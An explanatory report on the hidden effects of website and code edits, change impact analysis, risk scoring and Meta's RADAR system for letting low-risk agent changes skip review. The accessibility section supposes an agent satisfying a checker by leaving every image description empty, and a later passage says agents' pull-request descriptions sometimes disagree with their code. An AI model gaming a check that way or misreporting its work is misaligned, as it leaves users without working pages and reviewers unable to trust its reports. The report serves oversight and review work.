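An editor can check every sentence on an online shop's returns page and still break something by publishing the edit. The preview shows only that page, but other pages may share some of its text, link to its address or repeat its terms. Search engines and screen readers also use parts of the page's code that the preview doesn't display.

### Shared blocks and templates

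Most content management systems let people write a piece of text once and place it on many pages. A shop might keep its delivery terms in a shared block at the foot of 2,000 product pages. If an agent working on one product shortens that block, all 2,000 pages change.

Wikipedia articles share blocks of content called templates. On 16 August 2021, somebody vandalised one, and swastikas covered articles about Jennifer Lopez, Ben Affleck and many others. An administrator quoted by Gizmodo put the number of affected pages at 53,000. Some of these articles were protected against vandalism, but the template was not. Griffin (2021) reported in *Wikipedia apparently hacked to display swastikas across different pages* that the change did not show up as a revision to the affected articles. Their page histories therefore contained no bad edit to undo. Input (2021) reported that volunteers fixed the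 template within five minutes. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a less obvious error, such as a wrong date.

Before approving a change to a shared block, an editor should look at the list of pages that use it. Many systems have a "where used" report for this, and Wikipedia has a tool called "What links here". The list won't include pages where somebody copied and pasted the text.

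Pages also share scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. In 2013, a developer for the British health website NHS Choices mistyped the address of a Google script as "googleaspis" instead of "googleapis", a spokesperson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Website Not Hacked, Just Exploited*. In February 2014, after somebody had taken over the misspelt address, more than 800 pages began sending visitors to advertisements or malware. The NHS could not tell whether that person had noticed the typo, according to Silicon UK's *NHS Choices Website Typo Sends Users Into Malware Danger*. A preview of the site in 2013 would probably have looked fine, but a list of the outside addresses it loaded scripts from would have included an unfamiliar one.

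An edit to a page that hardly anyone reads can also affect a whole site. In March 2026, a staff member at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was reviewing user-written scripts with an account that had extensive permissions across Wikimedia's sites. A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator (2026), the foundation's issue tracker, traced the incident to an edit that loaded hundreds of these scripts through the staff member's personal script page. Dormant malicious code was activated and spread to a script file that affects all users, and about 3,996 pages changed, according to SC Media. According to the foundation's statement, reposted in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026), the code was active for 23 minutes and the foundation then blocked editing for about two hours. A content agent's account should therefore have limited permissions,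 because an agent that only updates product pages does not need to edit site-wide files.

### Changed addresses and redirects

Some systems build a page's web address from its title. If an agent renames "Returns" to "Returns and refunds", the page's address may change, and links in old emails and on other sites will lead to a "not found" error. A redirect prevents this by sending visitors from the old address to the new one.

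Visitors usually can't tell a permanent redirect from a temporary one, but Google shows the new address in search results after a permanent redirect and the old one after a temporary redirect. Somebody therefore has to check the status code the server returns as well as click the link. The code is 301 or 308 for a permanent redirect and 302, 303 or 307 for a temporary one.

Google's advice on how long to keep redirects varies. Its *Change of Address tool* says at least 180 days after a site moves to a new domain, while its guide to site moves, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, says "generally at least 1 year" and preferably longer. The longer period is safer, since keeping a redirect takes very little effort and people may still follow links in old emails. An agent asked to tidy up a site's settings could delete years of redirects without changing any pages.

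A link checker can follow every link on the site and report those that fail. It won't find broken links to the site from elsewhere, but these appear in the server's log of "not found" requests once visitors follow them. Waiting for traffic to fall is a poor alternative because the cause can be hard to confirm. The software shop mypresta.rocks lost much of its Google traffic almost overnight in April 2026. After investigating, the shop's "best explanation" is a bug in the code that builds links to its products, but it does not claim to be certain.

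### Instructions that hide pages from search

A `noindex` tag is a one-line instruction in a page's code for search engines to leave the page out of their results. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops the page entirely once its crawler (the program that collects pages) has read the tag. Developers often put the tag on test versions of a site to keep unfinished pages out of searches. If the tag reaches the live site by accident, the pages look the same as before.

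In *Patreon Made a Big SEO Mistake*, Youngblood describes a `noindex` tag on every page of Patreon, a site where fans pay creators for their work. A user reported that Patreon had vanished from search engines, and Patreon fixed the problem within four hours. Youngblood estimates that the tag had been there for 28 to 52 hours.

Removing the tag doesn't bring the pages back immediately, because Google has to visit each one again. That can take months for less important pages, though site owners can ask for a new visit. An agent trying to hide a page may also leave it in the search results if it both adds a `noindex` tag and blocks the page in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to open. A crawler that obeys the file never sees the tag.

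Google gives site owners a report of pages where its crawler found a noindex tag, but only after the crawler has read the tag. Lighthouse, Google's automated page tester, can find the tag before publication. But according to Google's *Page is blocked from indexing*, Lighthouse looks only for instructions that block all search engines, so it would miss a tag aimed at Google alone. A more reliable check is to count the pages with any noindex tag before and after the change. If nobody asked to hide a page, the number should stay the same.

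### Prices and dates that machines read

Many pages contain a second, labeled copy of their main facts in the code, called structured data. Search engines, shopping services, maps and voice assistants can read a price or an opening time from it without interpreting the page's sentences.

If an agent changes only the visible text, the two copies no longer match. Schema.org, a vocabulary that the big search engines share, has a field called `merchantReturnDays` for the length of a returns period. Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and the agent updates the text but leaves 30 in that field. A search engine could still show customers the old period. The preview doesn't show the field, and a tool that checks only the format will accept 30 because it is a valid number.

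A program has to compare the labelled values with the visible ones to find the fault. Better still, the shop can store the number once and have the system fill in both places, so the agent changes only one number.

### Headings, labels and image descriptions

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Screen reader users move around a page mainly by its headings, according to WebAIM (2025), an American accessibility organisation. If an agent turns a heading into large bold text, the preview can look identical, but the screen reader no longer recognises it as a heading. An agent can also remove the label showing what to type in a form field, or lose the written description of a photograph when it replaces the image.

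The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for web accessibility. Each February, WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of about a million popular sites. The 2026 figures below come from WebAIM (2026) and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected errors per home page | 56.8 | 51 | 56.1 |
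| Home pages with a detected WCAG failure | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Home pages that skip a heading level | 37.9% | 39% | 41.8% |

In 2026, 53.1% of home pages had an image without a description, slightly fewer than the year before, and 51% had a form field without a label, slightly more. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) notes that nearly half of the images without descriptions were links, so a screen reader could not announce where those links led.

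Agiledrop, a web agency that sells accessibility services, says WebAIM partly blames AI-assisted coding for the worse results. That may be right, but the survey doesn't record how people made the pages. The first two figures for 2026 are also almost the same as those for 2024, and the improvement in 2025 is as hard to explain as the decline in 2026.

Since most pages already have errors, a rule that every edited page must have none would block nearly everything. A reviewer can compare the number of errors before and after the edit and reject any increase. But an automated checker can't judge whether an image description is good, so a person has to read at least some of them. WebAIM's checker accepts an image with a deliberately empty description, which is the correct way to mark a decorative image. An agent told to fix missing descriptions could leave them all empty and get a perfect score,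 and blind customers would have no description of the product images.

### Translations and stored copies

Each translation of a page is usually a separate page. When the shop changes the return period on its English page from 30 days to 14, the German page still shows 30 unless somebody updates it. Comparing the dates of the last edits shows which translations may be out of date. A program can also compare the numbers on each version, since "14" is written the same way in English and German.

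Old copies of a page can also remain on the shop's own servers. Softpedia's *The site hasn’t been hacked* (2014) reports that NHS Choices had to update the stored copies of the affected pages after correcting its mistyped script address. An editor should check the published page without logging in, because many systems show logged-in staff a fresh copy while the public still gets a stored one.

### Hundreds of edits at once

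In February 2025, US Defense Department leaders ordered staff to remove content about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the department's public sites, according to *Defense Department reassesses archived content* (Lopez, 2025). The Associated Press counted 26,000 images that the department had flagged or removed (American Homefront Project, 2025). The removed content included a tribute to the baseball player Jackie Robinson's army service. PBS reported that a page about Charles Calvin Rogers, a Black general who received the Medal of Honor, moved to an address containing "deimedal-of-honor" and that visitors got a "not found" message.

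It isn't clear how much AI contributed to this. In MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), the department's chief spokesman blames "AI tools and other software". An official quoted in OutKick's *Jackie Robinson Web Page Purge Due To Human Error* said that employees had flagged the pages with little oversight, and that software then removed whatever they had marked. My Central Oregon's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website* attributes the removals to the search terms. These accounts could all describe parts of the same process. If the search terms were too broad, a reviewer who checked each page against them would have approved the wrong removals. Someone reading the full list of titles would have been more likely to notice the problem.

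A large set of new pages can break Google's spam policies even if every page is accurate and well written. For example, an agent might write 500 pages for the shop, one for each town it delivers to, that differ only in the town's name. The policies prohibit "scaled content abuse", which is generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. They also cover sets of very similar pages made to catch searches for particular places. Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

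The rules apply no matter how the site's owner made the pages. Google's separate guidance on generative AI says the technology can be useful but warns against producing many pages "without adding value for users". Pages with each town's actual delivery days and collection points would be much easier to defend. A reviewer who sees only the Leeds page can't tell which kind of set it belongs to.

Editing existing pages can also make them contradict one another. If the shop asks the agent to change the returns period on 500 product pages, the agent may update the 495 that say "30 days" and miss the 5 that say "one month". Each of those 5 pages still makes sense when read alone.

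### Sampling and checks on the whole set

Few editors will read all 500 pages, and a small random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a few of them. Suppose 5 of the 500 pages (1%) are wrong and an editor reads 20 at random. Each page has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all 20 are right is about 0.99^20, or 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 5 wrong pages, the editor would have to read 225.

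That assumes the editor recognises the fault on sight. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of missing it in a sample of 20 rises to about 90%. Samples work much better for common faults. If 10% of the pages are wrong, an editor who always recognises the fault has about a 12% chance of missing it in a sample of 20.

Small samples also work well for finding faults that come from a shared template. In a 2013 pilot study by Velleman and Geest, cited in a WebAIM study of university and government sites, a site's home page and 13 random pages contained 93% of the types of accessibility error. But finding most types of error is much easier than finding every page with a wrong number. A sensible sample includes at least one page from each template and language, with the rest chosen at random.

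For rare faults, a program can check all 500 pages and give the editor a short summary. Useful items include:

- every returns period mentioned on the pages, with the number of pages that give it
- titles that appear more than once, and pages that are nearly identical
- the number of live pages, redirects, `noindex` tags and missing image descriptions, before and after the edits

In the returns example, the first of these would read "14 days: 495 pages; one month: 5 pages". The editor could find the mistake in seconds without opening the correct pages. Such a summary covers only what somebody thought to count, so the editor should still read the 20 pages in case the agent did something unexpected.

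## Tracing what a change can affect

Change impact analysis means working out before deployment which parts of a system a change can affect. A "where used" report for a shared block of text is a simple form of it. Programs need more complex analysis because one function may call another, which calls a third in a different file.

*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) describes two questions developers face: which parts they have to modify to make the intended change, and which other parts that change may affect. A diff covers only the parts the agent modified, so the reviewer still has to work out what else the change may affect. The agent may not have considered this.

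### The basic method

Most methods use a dependency graph, a map of which components use which others. A component can be a function, a file, a web page or a whole program. The analysis has four steps:

1. Build the graph. If the basket page calls the price function, the graph has a link from the basket to that function.
2. Mark the items that the change modifies.
3. Follow the links backwards to everything that uses a marked item, then to everything that uses those, and stop when nothing new turns up.
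4. Report the items found, along with their owners and the tests that cover them.

Suppose the online shop's basket calls the price function, the checkout page uses the basket, and the phone app uses the checkout page. The diff shows only the price function, but the first round of step 3 finds the basket, the second finds the checkout page, and the third finds the app. Their owners matter because GitHub automatically requests reviews only from the owners of modified files. The tests matter because passed checks are no evidence about the checkout page if none of them covers it.

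Following every link can produce a very long list. Stengg and colleagues mention Chianti, a tool for Java programs that on average marked 52% of one program's unit tests as affected. Their own code analysis stops after one step, so in the shop it would find the basket but not the checkout page or the app.

Another option is to keep the distant items but rank them lower. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, describe a tool that picks the tests a coding agent should run after a change. It gives each test a score:

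score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

Here *w* is a weight for the type of link, and *c* is a confidence value for links of that type. A test that directly exercises the changed code has *w* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, so it scores about 0.97. A test that reaches the code through one to three calls scores 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file scores 0.49. Alonso and colleagues set these constants by judgement and then tuned them, so the scores are useful for sorting but aren't probabilities. A team could sort a reviewer's list of components the same way.

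### Where the links come from

A tool builds a static call graph from the source code without running it. The main advantage of this graph is that it includes code that no test runs. It can miss calls that are determined only while the program is running, for example when the program picks a function by a name stored in a settings file.

A tool can find such links by recording which functions and files the program uses during tests or real visits. The recording covers only what happened while the tool was on. If nobody bought a gift card that day, the recording has no links from the gift-card code.

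A build system turns source files into programs, so it records which files go into each program. Developers can query that record for the "affected targets" of a change, meaning everything the system would have to rebuild or retest. Planview, a software company, describes a plug-in for the Java build system Maven that uses the changed files and the dependencies between projects to decide which projects' tests to run. The result is coarse because it includes every program that contains a changed file, even if the program never runs the changed line.

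Change history can also suggest dependencies. If developers edited the shop's product feed in nine of the last ten commits that touched price formatting, the two probably depend on each other, even if neither calls the other. But new files have no history, and unrelated files can change together when someone commits a whole day's work at once. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2024) notes that these methods can need a large history, and that using recorded runs can take a lot of resources.

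Infrastructure tools such as Terraform manage servers, databases and permissions from written configuration files. Before applying a change, they can list what they would create, modify or delete. This preview is very useful when a small adjustment would cause the tool to delete a database and create a new one. But it doesn't show which programs rely on the settings being changed. For Cloudflare's permissions change in November 2025, such a list would presumably have included the new permissions but not the query that broke.

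The table applies each method to an agent's change to the function that formats the shop's prices. The shop saves some formatted prices in its database, where the product feed reads them.

| Method | What it would probably find |
|---|---|
| Static call graph | Every component that calls the function, but not the feed |
| Recorded runs | The feed, if the tool records database use and the feed ran during the recording |
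| Build-system query | Every program that includes the function |
| Change history | The feed, if developers often had to edit it after earlier format changes |
| Infrastructure preview | Nothing, because no server or database settings change |

Some tools combine several of these methods. *An Adaptive Approach to Impact Analysis from Change Requests to Source Code* (Gethers, Kagdi and colleagues, 2011) describes one that starts with the wording of a bug report and adds recorded runs and change history. This approach could suit work with agents because a team can estimate what a change will affect before the agent writes anything. If the agent then edits files well outside that estimate, the reviewer has a reason to ask why.

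### Precision and recall of an impact list

An impact list's precision is the share of listed components that the change affects, and its recall is the share of affected components that the list includes.

Suppose the agent changes the price-formatting function so that it writes "£20" instead of "£20.00". The analysis lists 14 components that the change might affect. Ten components actually change behaviour, and 8 of those are on the list.

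- Precision is 8 / 14, or 57%.
- Recall is 8 / 10, or 80%.

The six false alarms are components that call the function only with prices such as £4.95, which look the same after the change. The two missed components are the product feed, which sends prices to shopping sites, and an email template. A nightly job calls the function and saves the result as text in the database. The feed and the template read that text instead of calling the function, so tracing the call graph leads only as far as the nightly job.

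A reviewer can find the six false alarms by opening all 14 listed components, but the list doesn't help them find the two that are missing. In practice, a reviewer can check a list's precision but not its recall, so even an empty list doesn't mean that a change is safe. To find missing components, the reviewer has to ask a separate question, such as where the program stores the function's results and what reads them.

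The shop could add database links to its graph. If that adds five components to the list, including the two missing ones, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 10 / 19, or 53%. The extra checking is worthwhile if each component takes a couple of minutes. But if the shop has 200 components and the tool lists them all, recall is also 100%, precision is 5%, and reviewers will soon stop reading the list.

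Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1-score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67% for the original list. The score weights them equally, but a reviewer would usually rather check a few components unnecessarily than miss one that sends wrong prices to customers.

### How accurate current tools are

Stengg and colleagues tested their tool, katIA, on 263 bug fixes from 22 open-source Java projects. Given the bug report and the main changes for each fix, the tool had to identify the other code that developers had created or modified as a consequence. It first collected the direct links in the code, then used a language model to remove wrong entries and add missing ones. One version did this with a single prompt, and the other divided the work among three agents.

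| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct code links alone | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Links plus one prompt (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Links plus three agents (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 32.9% | 33.8% |

The best version in the table still missed about two-thirds of the code that developers had to edit. These figures are discouraging, but the test counts only edited code as correct. In the pricing example, the basket starts showing "£20" without anyone editing it. A reviewer would want the basket on the list, but the test would count it as a false alarm. The precision figures therefore probably understate how useful the lists would be in review.

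The labels used as correct answers were also uncertain. Three researchers labelled the same 100 commits, and their sets of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average before they resolved their disagreements. They left out 117 commits that lacked either a main change or a consequence, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms katIA raises when a change affects nothing else.

The three-agent version took about 11 seconds per change, fast enough to run on every pull request. Repeatability varied between models. When Stengg and colleagues ran the single prompt three times on each change, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical lists for 262 of the 263 changes, but GPT-5.4 Mini did so for only 57. If a list changes from run to run, a team can't tell whether a component disappeared because the agent fixed something or because the model left it out by chance.

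Dependencies between parts of the code seem to matter. In an earlier study, *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) gave GPT-5 the names of the main changes in 40 commits and a web link to the code, but no dependency graph. For at least half the commits, it named none of the affected code correctly. Showing it the diff helped on some commits but left the median score at zero. The model had to look up files on GitHub through web searches, so the result is a poor guide to what a current agent can do with a local copy of the whole repository.

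Language models have done better on written requirements, which state what a system should do. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) reports that a tool based on GPT-4o found 85.7% of the affected requirements while a person had to inspect only 3.0% of all requirements. With added knowledge of the subject, the figures were 95.8% and 3.4%. It would be risky to expect the same from code, because the evidence comes from two datasets and requirements state their meaning in ordinary sentences. Web pages may be a closer match, for instance when a shop wants to know which of its pages repeat a returns policy.

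### Impact information in front of reviewers

A list of what a change affects must be useful to the reviewer as well as accurate. Wen, Gilbert and colleagues, in *BLIMP Tracer* (2018), surveyed developers on a product team at Dell EMC, a maker of data-storage systems, about how they judged a change's effects. Of the 16 who answered, 12 relied on their own knowledge of the software, 11 asked other experts, and 10 used tools such as text search. Only two had ever used a dedicated impact analysis tool. One developer spent 70–80% of his reviewing time assessing a change's effects, explaining that "The real problems come with the files that depend on the change."

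Wen and colleagues then built a tool that followed the team's build graph from the changed files to the finished products and listed the affected products in a review comment. A team lead with ten requests waiting could see that a short change to a shared library would affect several customers' products, while a much longer change would affect only one. The tool refreshed its graph twice a day. If a change added files or edited the build instructions, the tool warned that its list might be incomplete.

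Five developers compared the tool with their usual methods, and all five identified the affected products faster and more accurately with it. The paper's summary gives the number of developers in the study as 45, which is actually the number of on-site staff who received the survey. Five people are enough to show that the tool was usable, but too few to estimate how much time it would save or determine whether it would prevent failures.

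Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes got a less favourable result in *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis* (2019). They asked 11 people, eight of them graduate students, to find planted bugs in JavaScript changes and locate calls to a modified function. Each person used an ordinary diff for some tasks, a diff with standard impact analysis for others, and a diff with a more selective analysis called SemCIA for the rest. Standard impact analysis gave no statistically significant benefit over the diff alone.

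Hanam and colleagues blame irrelevant results, such as those a line-based tool produces when a developer moves an opening bracket to a new line. Such a tool counts the function as changed and marks everything that uses its result. The researchers' own tool, SemCIA, compares the structure of the code instead, so it ignores the bracket. Switching from line-based to structural comparison removed between 23% and 49% of the links, depending on their type. SemCIA also separates kinds of effect, such as a new value and a new call.

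| Task | Time saved with SemCIA, compared with a diff |
|---|---|
| Find a variable that hides another of the same name | 46–75% |
| Find a wrong or missing argument in a call | 76–84% |
| Find the calls to a modified function | 29–59% |
| Find a wrong condition | No clear difference |

The wrong conditions were already easy to find in the diff, and some participants said SemCIA made finding them harder by hiding nearby lines. Only two to five people tried each combination of tool and change, so the exact percentages mean little. All the tools worked within a single file, so the experiment didn't test the distant effects that reviewers most need help with. Still, the experiment is good evidence that adding a long, unselective list to a diff may not help.

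The most recent experiment, *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026), changes how a pull request looks. It groups changed functions by which ones call each other, so a reviewer reads a function and then the functions it relies on. The researchers examined 15 pull requests by hand and found that 58 of the 110 functions a reviewer needed to read to understand another function were in a different file from it. GitHub lists files alphabetically, which can put such files far apart.

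Seven developers each reviewed one pull request on GitHub and another with CG-Diff. They found it easier to get an overview and move around with CG-Diff, though some lost track when the same function appeared in several groups. Gyawali and colleagues didn't count how many faults the developers found. CG-Diff doesn't cover unmodified code, so it wouldn't have shown reviewers the shop's basket. In the typical pull request in their larger sample of 7,490, call links connected only 30% of the changed functions, which limits how much this layout can help.

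Better evidence may come from research on build files, where a one-line edit can alter many programs. In 2024, Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh proposed a tool that summarises the effects of such edits. Nejati and colleagues (2026) published a plan for a controlled experiment to test whether that kind of information helps reviewers.

### Giving the graph to the agent

A coding agent can also use a dependency graph before it opens a pull request. CodeGraph, an open-source tool described in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), indexes a repository so that an agent can look up everything that depends on a function, or the test files that cover a source file. A reviewer could ask the agent to include this output in the pull request description, but running the commands separately would be safer, since agents' descriptions sometimes disagree with their code.

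Alonso and colleagues tested whether such information prevents damage. They gave an agent based on a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, 100 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects, and counted how many previously passing tests its changes broke. With ordinary instructions, the agent broke 6.08% of those tests. It broke 1.82% when it was told to write tests first and given a text file listing the tests related to each source file.

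Almost all of that improvement comes from two tasks. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the list and 12 with it. In the other, it broke all 80 without the list and submitted no change with it. Together, these tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. Without those two tasks, the rates are about 1.8% and 1.7%. The share of submitted changes that broke at least one test didn't fall (26 of 86 without the list, 25 of 74 with it). The list may have prevented two very bad changes, but two cases are too few to rule out luck.

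When the agent was told to write tests first but got no list of relevant tests, it broke 9.94%. So a general instruction to be careful about side effects is probably a poor substitute for telling an agent what to check. The experiment used a compressed model on consumer hardware, and stronger agents may behave differently.

### What a reach assessment records

A list of components doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. A reach assessment adds who would be affected, how serious the effect would be, how long the shop would take to notice, and whether it could undo the damage. For three of the components in the pricing example, the record might look like this:

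| | Basket page | Product feed | Order email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the new format | Every buyer | Shoppers on partner sites | Everyone who places an order |
| Worst likely effect | Prices look inconsistent | Partners reject the prices and stop listing products | Prices look inconsistent |
| Time to notice | Minutes | A day, when the partners' error reports arrive | Unknown, unless a customer complains |
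| Can the shop undo it? | Yes, with a revert | Partly, by sending a new feed and waiting | No |

The analysis missed two components, the feed and the email, which are also the hardest to correct. I invented that overlap for this example, but stored and sent data are often both easy to miss and hard to correct, because a copy leaves the program that created it.

The time to notice a fault can matter more than the time to fix it. If the shop sends 300 order emails an hour, notices the fault after four hours and takes another half hour to stop it, 1,350 customers get a faulty email. An alert that cut the four hours to ten minutes would reduce that to 200. Halving the repair time instead would prevent only 75 faulty emails. A long delay can also make the repair harder, as Microsoft found when it had to reverse a change that was more than three months old.

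The number of people affected shouldn't outweigh severity. An awkward price format on every page is a nuisance, whereas a wrong allergy warning on one product could put someone in hospital, so it is better to record the factors separately than to multiply them into one figure. If nobody knows one of them, the author should write "unknown" and name someone who could find out. A reach assessment doesn't cover how likely the change is to fail, which statistical risk scores are meant to estimate.

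### NIST control CM-4

Many organisations are formally required to do some of this. NIST's *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a US government catalogue of security and privacy controls, includes control CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse changes to a system for possible effects on security and privacy before making them. myctrl.tools' *CM-4 Impact Analyses*, which reproduces the control, lists it under the privacy baseline and the low, moderate and high security baselines, so organisations that adopt those baselines must meet it even for systems with modest security needs.

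The accompanying discussion, which *CM-4 Impact Analyses* also reproduces, assigns the analysis to staff with security or privacy responsibilities and the skills to judge the change. They review the organisation's security and privacy plans, the system's design documents and its operating procedures to see how the change might affect existing protections. They also work with the people concerned to consider its effects on supply-chain partners. On a plain reading, a coding agent can prepare material for this analysis, but a list that only the agent has examined doesn't satisfy the control.

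A supply-chain version of the control, also on myctrl.tools, extends the analysis to connected systems and networks and calls for the involvement of system and security engineers. It also cites an enhancement, CM-4(1), as a way to protect a system from weaknesses introduced through its test environment.

CM-4 covers only effects on security and privacy, so an oddly formatted price falls outside it. It doesn't call for a dependency graph or a count of affected users, but it covers effects that a graph of the code would miss. Suppose an agent adds each customer's email address to the shop's error log to make faults easier to trace. No other component calls the new line, so tracing dependencies would find nothing affected. The person doing the CM-4 analysis would still need to find out who can read the log, how long the shop keeps it and whether an outside company stores a copy.

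## Scoring risk and deciding which changes need a person

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. That likelihood can be very different from what the number of pages or customers affected would suggest. Correcting a typo in an online shop's footer alters every page but is very unlikely to break one. If an agent rewrites the refund rule for gift cards, few customers are affected, but the agent could easily get the rule wrong.

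Data from Meta suggest that how widely code is used is a poor guide to whether changing it will cause an incident. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) measured how central each change's files were in the company's call graph. Centrality made no detectable difference to the chance of an incident once the model accounted for other factors, such as whether the same files had been involved in an earlier incident, possibly because engineers take more care with widely used code. The model also didn't weight incidents by severity, so faults in central code may still do more harm.

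### From code freezes to a score for every change

Meta first used risk scores to loosen its code freezes, which are periods when developers may not merge changes, such as the holiday shopping season. A freeze prevents incidents but also holds up many harmless changes. Meta began by freezing everything, then asked experts to name the folders where changes were most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues checked this method against past data and found that it would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of incidents. A statistical model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% of incidents while holding back the same share of changes.

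That model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The strongest factors were whether a change touched files involved in an earlier incident, whether it touched core services that other teams relied on, and how much code it changed. In the winter freeze of 2023, the model held back 16% of changes, and developers landed about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer incidents. The model may not account for all of this improvement, since the two winters could have differed in other ways.

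Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, then tested whether language models could do better. They trained a model on past changes to predict, from a change's title, code and author's test plan, "1" if it had caused an incident and "0" if it had not. They call the probability that the model assigns to "1" a Diff Risk Score.

The test used 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, all later than the training data, and 305 of them had caused incidents. Meta defines an incident as the failure of a product's core function with no workaround, a serious problem reported by many customers, or an important fault in privacy, security, pricing or billing.

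| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model has an advantage over the regression because it reads the code. The regression could flag a change that only adds comments because the change touches a file with a bad history. But even with the language model, 11.5% of the incidents (about 35) came from the half of changes it scored as safer.

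By 2025, Meta had found 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing which tests to run, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025). During one partner event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta describes the impact on production as minimal but gives no incident count.

The Diff Risk Score covers code, but Meta said that configuration changes cause another large share of its incidents and that its models for those were at an earlier stage. This is a serious gap for a team hoping to copy the method, since Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began with a change to database permissions.

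### What flagging one change in ten achieves

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. These figures are an example, and the paper reports no test behind them. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta, which would be 200 out of 100,000.

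| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Changes that cause an incident | 120 | 80 |
| Incident rate | 1.2% | 0.089% |

A flagged change is therefore about 13.5 times as risky as an unflagged one. This ratio depends only on the two percentages, not on how common incidents are: (0.6 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.9) = 13.5. The best language model in the 2024 test caught 42.3%, which gives a ratio of about 6.6.

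Whichever figure is right, nearly all the flagged changes are harmless. In the example, 9,880 of the 10,000 would have caused no incident, so a reviewer who read one flagged change a day would find a dangerous one about every 83 days. The score is useful for sorting changes, so that people spend their time on the tenth that contains 60% of the dangerous ones, but it would be unreasonable to treat a high score as proof that a change is bad.

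The other 40%, or 80 incidents, come from the unflagged changes. A team that deploys all of these changes without human review accepts whichever of those incidents reviewers would have prevented.

### How RADAR decides

Meta now uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review, because the volume of code has grown. Adams and colleagues report that over one year the average change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. If the two figures cover the same work, each developer now lands about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

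Meta's answer is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It treats changes differently according to who or what wrote them. Many of the agent-written ones come from RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from "runbooks". A runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code or fixing broken tests. A RACER change has to get through these gates to land without a human reviewer:

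1. It must come from a runbook that Meta has accepted into the scheme.
2. Over the previous 60 days, that runbook's changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. There must also be enough changes to judge by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.
3. The change must not touch open-source code or code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. It also must not be of a kind that needs additional reviews.
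4. Its Diff Risk Score must be among the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the runbook has a strong safety record.
5. A language model reads the code and looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and a single warning sign sends the change to a person.
6. The runbook must not have used up its daily allowance, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
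7. The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Each gate partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. The score is based on past failures, while the language model assesses what the current change does. Regardless of the score, the exclusions keep out some areas where a mistake would be serious. The daily allowance limits how far a faulty runbook can spread a mistake before anyone notices.

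The 60-day record is weak evidence of safety unless the runbook lands many changes. If a runbook were only as safe as the average change at Meta, two in a thousand of its changes would cause an incident. It would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after 100 changes (0.998^100), and a 30% chance after 600, which is 10 a day for 60 days. It takes about 1,500 changes without an incident to be 95% confident that a runbook is safer than average. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires.

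The AI review relies on a list of change types that count as safe, which includes adding log entries. An agent that writes customers' email addresses into the shop's error log has made that type of change. Meta's model also checks for security problems, so it might well catch this, but only if it classifies an ordinary-looking log entry as a leak.

The final delay gives people a chance to object but doesn't require anyone to look, so a change that nobody opens still lands. This is less review than a silent approval, which at least requires somebody to press a button. Adams and colleagues don't say how long the delay lasts or how often anyone uses it.

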